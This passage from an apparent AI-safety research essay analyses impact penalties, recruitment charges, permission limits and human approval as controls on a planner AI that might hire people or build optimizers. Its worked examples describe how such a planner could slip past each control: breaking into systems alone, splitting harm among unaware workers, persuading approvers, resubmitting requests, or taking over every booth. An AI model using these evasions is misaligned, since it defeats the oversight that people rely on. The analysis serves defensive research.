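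The impact rule barely penalizes hiring a plumber unless the hire becomes news. For the ally and the group, the penalty depends on what the planner expects them to do. If their campaign could go in many directions, the planner may be unable to predict much of its effect, and the rule penalizes only predicted effects. The planner would then have a reason to choose erratic allies or to avoid finding out what its allies intend.

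An approval rule doesn't cover building an optimizer, so a designer would have to keep the creation penalty as well. Persuading an ally is a form of recruiting, but it involves no contract or payment that would alert the approver, and the designer would have to decide when a conversation becomes recruitment. A donation to a group needs approval only if the group does something for the planner in return. Recruiting each unaware worker also needs approval, but an approver who sees the errands one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

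### Building, hiring or acting alone

Charging for recruitment may lead a planner to avoid people and act alone. This is safe only if the planner can't do much harm alone. Suppose that in the job with 60 vans it has four options, with these scores before any charge:

- work modestly with one booth: 4
- break into the booking systems itself, without building another agent: 30
- hire contractors: 42
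- build an optimizer: 60

| Charge for building | Charge for hiring | Charge for breaking in | Planner's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Build | 60 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Hire | 42 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | Break in | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | Build | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | Work modestly | 4 |

The danger in the third row is that a charge of 20 for hiring leads the planner to break in rather than act modestly, because breaking in scores 30 and hiring only 22. Breaking in also removes the contractors who might have refused to help or reported the planner. In the fourth row, a high charge for hiring and a low one for building push the planner back to building. Building scores higher than hiring whenever the charge for building is less than the charge for hiring plus 18.

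The impact rule could avoid this by penalizing each plan for its effects. If the penalty μR were 1 for working modestly, 5 for hiring, 60 for breaking in and 90 for building, the scores would be 3, 37, −30 and −30, respectively. The planner would hire the contractors, which is a good outcome if they do little harm. If it planned to have them fill every booth in town, the penalty for hiring them would rise.

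*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a similar effect in ordinary delegation. Negotiating, writing contracts and checking work take time and resources, so below some level of complexity a system does better to do the task itself. A penalty for recruiting would raise that level. The paper also suggests sometimes giving people work that an AI system would otherwise do itself, so that they don't lose their skills. The penalty would discourage this too.

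### Would an impact charge forbid useful work?

Any visible act influences people. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this objection themselves, noting that the mere news that an AI system had done something might affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of AI. Hiring makes the problem worse because every recruit sees something of what the system does.

One of their replies is to exempt the planner's output. A second device sends random messages if the planner is off, and R compares only worlds in which the same message went out, so the planner isn't penalized for the effects of its message. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this doesn't make the message itself safe. With this exemption, the impact rule would also have the same gap as the creation penalty, because a planner can recruit entirely by message, and whatever its recruits do in response would happen in both worlds.

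Another reply instead exempts success from the penalty. In its example, the planner recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces the recommendation if the planner is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. R then compares worlds with the planner and the announcement to worlds with the announcement but no planner. Without the planner, the chance of the announcement is one in a thousand. The planner can make success more likely without penalty, but it is penalized for any other way it changes the world.

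This works better for the vans. Suppose the customer announces on Friday that all 60 are done. In a world where this happened without the planner, somebody probably hired contractors, so the planner would incur only a small penalty for hiring them. It would still incur a large penalty for breaking into the booking systems. But if people usually met such deadlines by bribing booth owners, the comparison world would include bribery, and the penalty for that would be small too. The quantilizer's guarantee has a similar weakness, because it also depends on ordinary behaviour being mostly harmless.

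Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two AI systems that together aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off, where the laser misses and giving the right coordinate therefore has little impact. Both systems are actually on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if either system can see that the other is on, because the behaviour of the one that sees this becomes unpredictable. Keeping them from finding out would be hard if they could recruit others, since a contractor working for Alice might mention Bob.

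The same arithmetic can also work against the designer. If ten planners each hire one person to rent one booth, each has a small impact, but together they take every booth in town. The paper suggests making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, but acknowledges that this fixes one problem without ruling out others.

### Is there a safe setting of μ?

The obvious way to set μ is to start so high that the planner does nothing, then lower it until the planner does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the planner may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. These invented figures show how:

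| Plan | u | R |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Hire a few contractors | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Take over every booth | 1 | 0.40 |

Hiring a few contractors beats doing nothing only if μ is below 2, and beats the takeover only if μ is above 4, so the planner never chooses it at any value of μ. As the designer lowers μ, the planner does nothing until μ falls below 2.5, then takes over every booth.

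The problem here is that most of the impact comes from people seeing the AI system act at all. Suppose 0.28 of each active plan's impact comes from the news that an AI system has hired people or taken booths, and the designer exempts that effect. R is then 0.02 for the contractors and 0.12 for the takeover, and any μ between 4 and 30 makes the planner hire the contractors. So a safe range can exist, but the designer has to know which effects to exempt. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the planner may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

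*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a way to avoid choosing the weight in advance. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI systems, score each action and a cautious fallback. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. After each step, the weight on the penalty changes:

next weight = weight + η × (harm − α)

Harm is between 0 and 1, α is the average harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the step size. If α is 0.02, one fully harmful action raises the weight as much as 49 harmless ones lower it. The paper proves that average harm eventually falls to α or below, even if someone deliberately chooses situations that cause trouble. In its experiments, weaker overseers restrained a stronger system that was trying to do harm in a programming test, and the rate of harm came close to the target.

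The method needs a safe fallback and harm that somebody can observe soon afterwards, and hiring may provide neither. Once the contractors have started, falling back to doing nothing could leave them unpaid or the vans half-stripped. When a planner splits a harmful plan among unaware workers, people may not notice the harm until the last errand. The method's guarantee is also about averages and doesn't prevent the first disaster, so it suits frequent, small harms better than a takeover of every booth.

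### Limits on delegation

Recent proposals for AI systems that delegate mostly restrict permissions. This is close to Armstrong's idea of limiting influence, and so to the impact rule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends that a system delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions that part needs. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a person lets an AI agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times and can withdraw permission early.

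Other proposals resemble the remaining rules. *Intelligent AI Delegation* mentions rising fees for systems that keep reassigning a task. These amount to a small charge for directing, though they are meant to keep markets stable. The same paper describes points in a delegation chain where a system must either accept full liability for whatever happens further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. The second option is a form of human approval. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes a version in which several principals must agree, and it also limits how many times systems can pass authority on. That limit is closest to a directing charge, but it applies no matter how much a system would gain by exceeding it.

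Permissions restrict software well because a program usually has only the access that somebody gives it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a ceiling on what an AI system's subagents may do. A subagent launched outside the scheme escapes the ceiling, but it also lacks credentials, so other systems in the scheme won't interact with it. A human contractor already has a bank account, a driving licence and the right to sign a lease. A planner that hires ten people to rent booths doesn't delegate any of these, so a ceiling on delegated permissions doesn't limit them. The penalty on creating agents has much the same gap.

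Existing AI systems with their own permissions can cause the same problem. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that limiting what helpers could do prevented unauthorized help better than limiting what others could ask of them. Penalizing harm reduced the harmful share of this help from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, while agents still helped on 70.5 per cent of tasks, down from 77.5. A designer can't impose such limits on human recruits, so the remaining option is to control whether the planner may hire them.

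### Can people approve each hire?

No law yet seems to require the kind of approval described in the fifth rule. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that nobody wrote contract or labour law for a market in which AI agents choose and pay workers. California's No Robo Bosses Act partly resembles the approval rule, but it covers disciplining and firing workers, not recruiting them. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the act stops employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions, and requires a person to corroborate the system's output if they rely on it primarily. The governor signed the act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

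The main objection to approval is that a planner can persuade the approver. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) questions what a human decision amounts to when someone checks a machine's output using the machine's own numbers. Colorado's new rules on automated decisions, which cover hiring, reflect a similar concern. According to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), if an AI system ranks or recommends an applicant and the employer reviews that output before deciding, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence, such as what else the recruiter looked at and whether they had the authority to disagree.

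Approvers also get tired. The 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected from RentAHuman offered 12,049 places, so spending one minute on each place would take about 200 hours. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit, and recommends saving the demanding checks for uncertain or important cases. The design in *Law at the Speed of AI* would record who gave each approval, which helps assign responsibility afterwards but doesn't prevent someone from approving a request without evaluating it.

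Requiring several approvers helps if they judge independently. Suppose a planner has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one person to approve a harmful hire. If three such people must all agree, its chance falls to 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. But if the same argument would persuade either all three or none of them, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Repeated attempts also weaken the safeguard, since 50 independent attempts at 2.7 per cent each give the planner about a 75 per cent chance of at least one approval.

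A designer can make persuasion harder by controlling how the planner asks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limits on message length and writing speed removed the AI system's advantage over practised debaters, so a short standard form should be safer than an open conversation. On the form, the planner could state the whole plan's purpose and list everyone it has already recruited, so an approver would see ten booth leases together. A refusal could also cover reworded versions of the request. The planner might still lie on the form, so somebody would need to check it against payments and messages.

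Stricter approval also blocks good hires. If each of the three approvers independently accepts an ordinary hire 90 per cent of the time, all three accept it only 73 per cent of the time. A designer could let one person approve a plumber and require all three to approve a large workforce, or anyone who can open a locked door or access a booking system.
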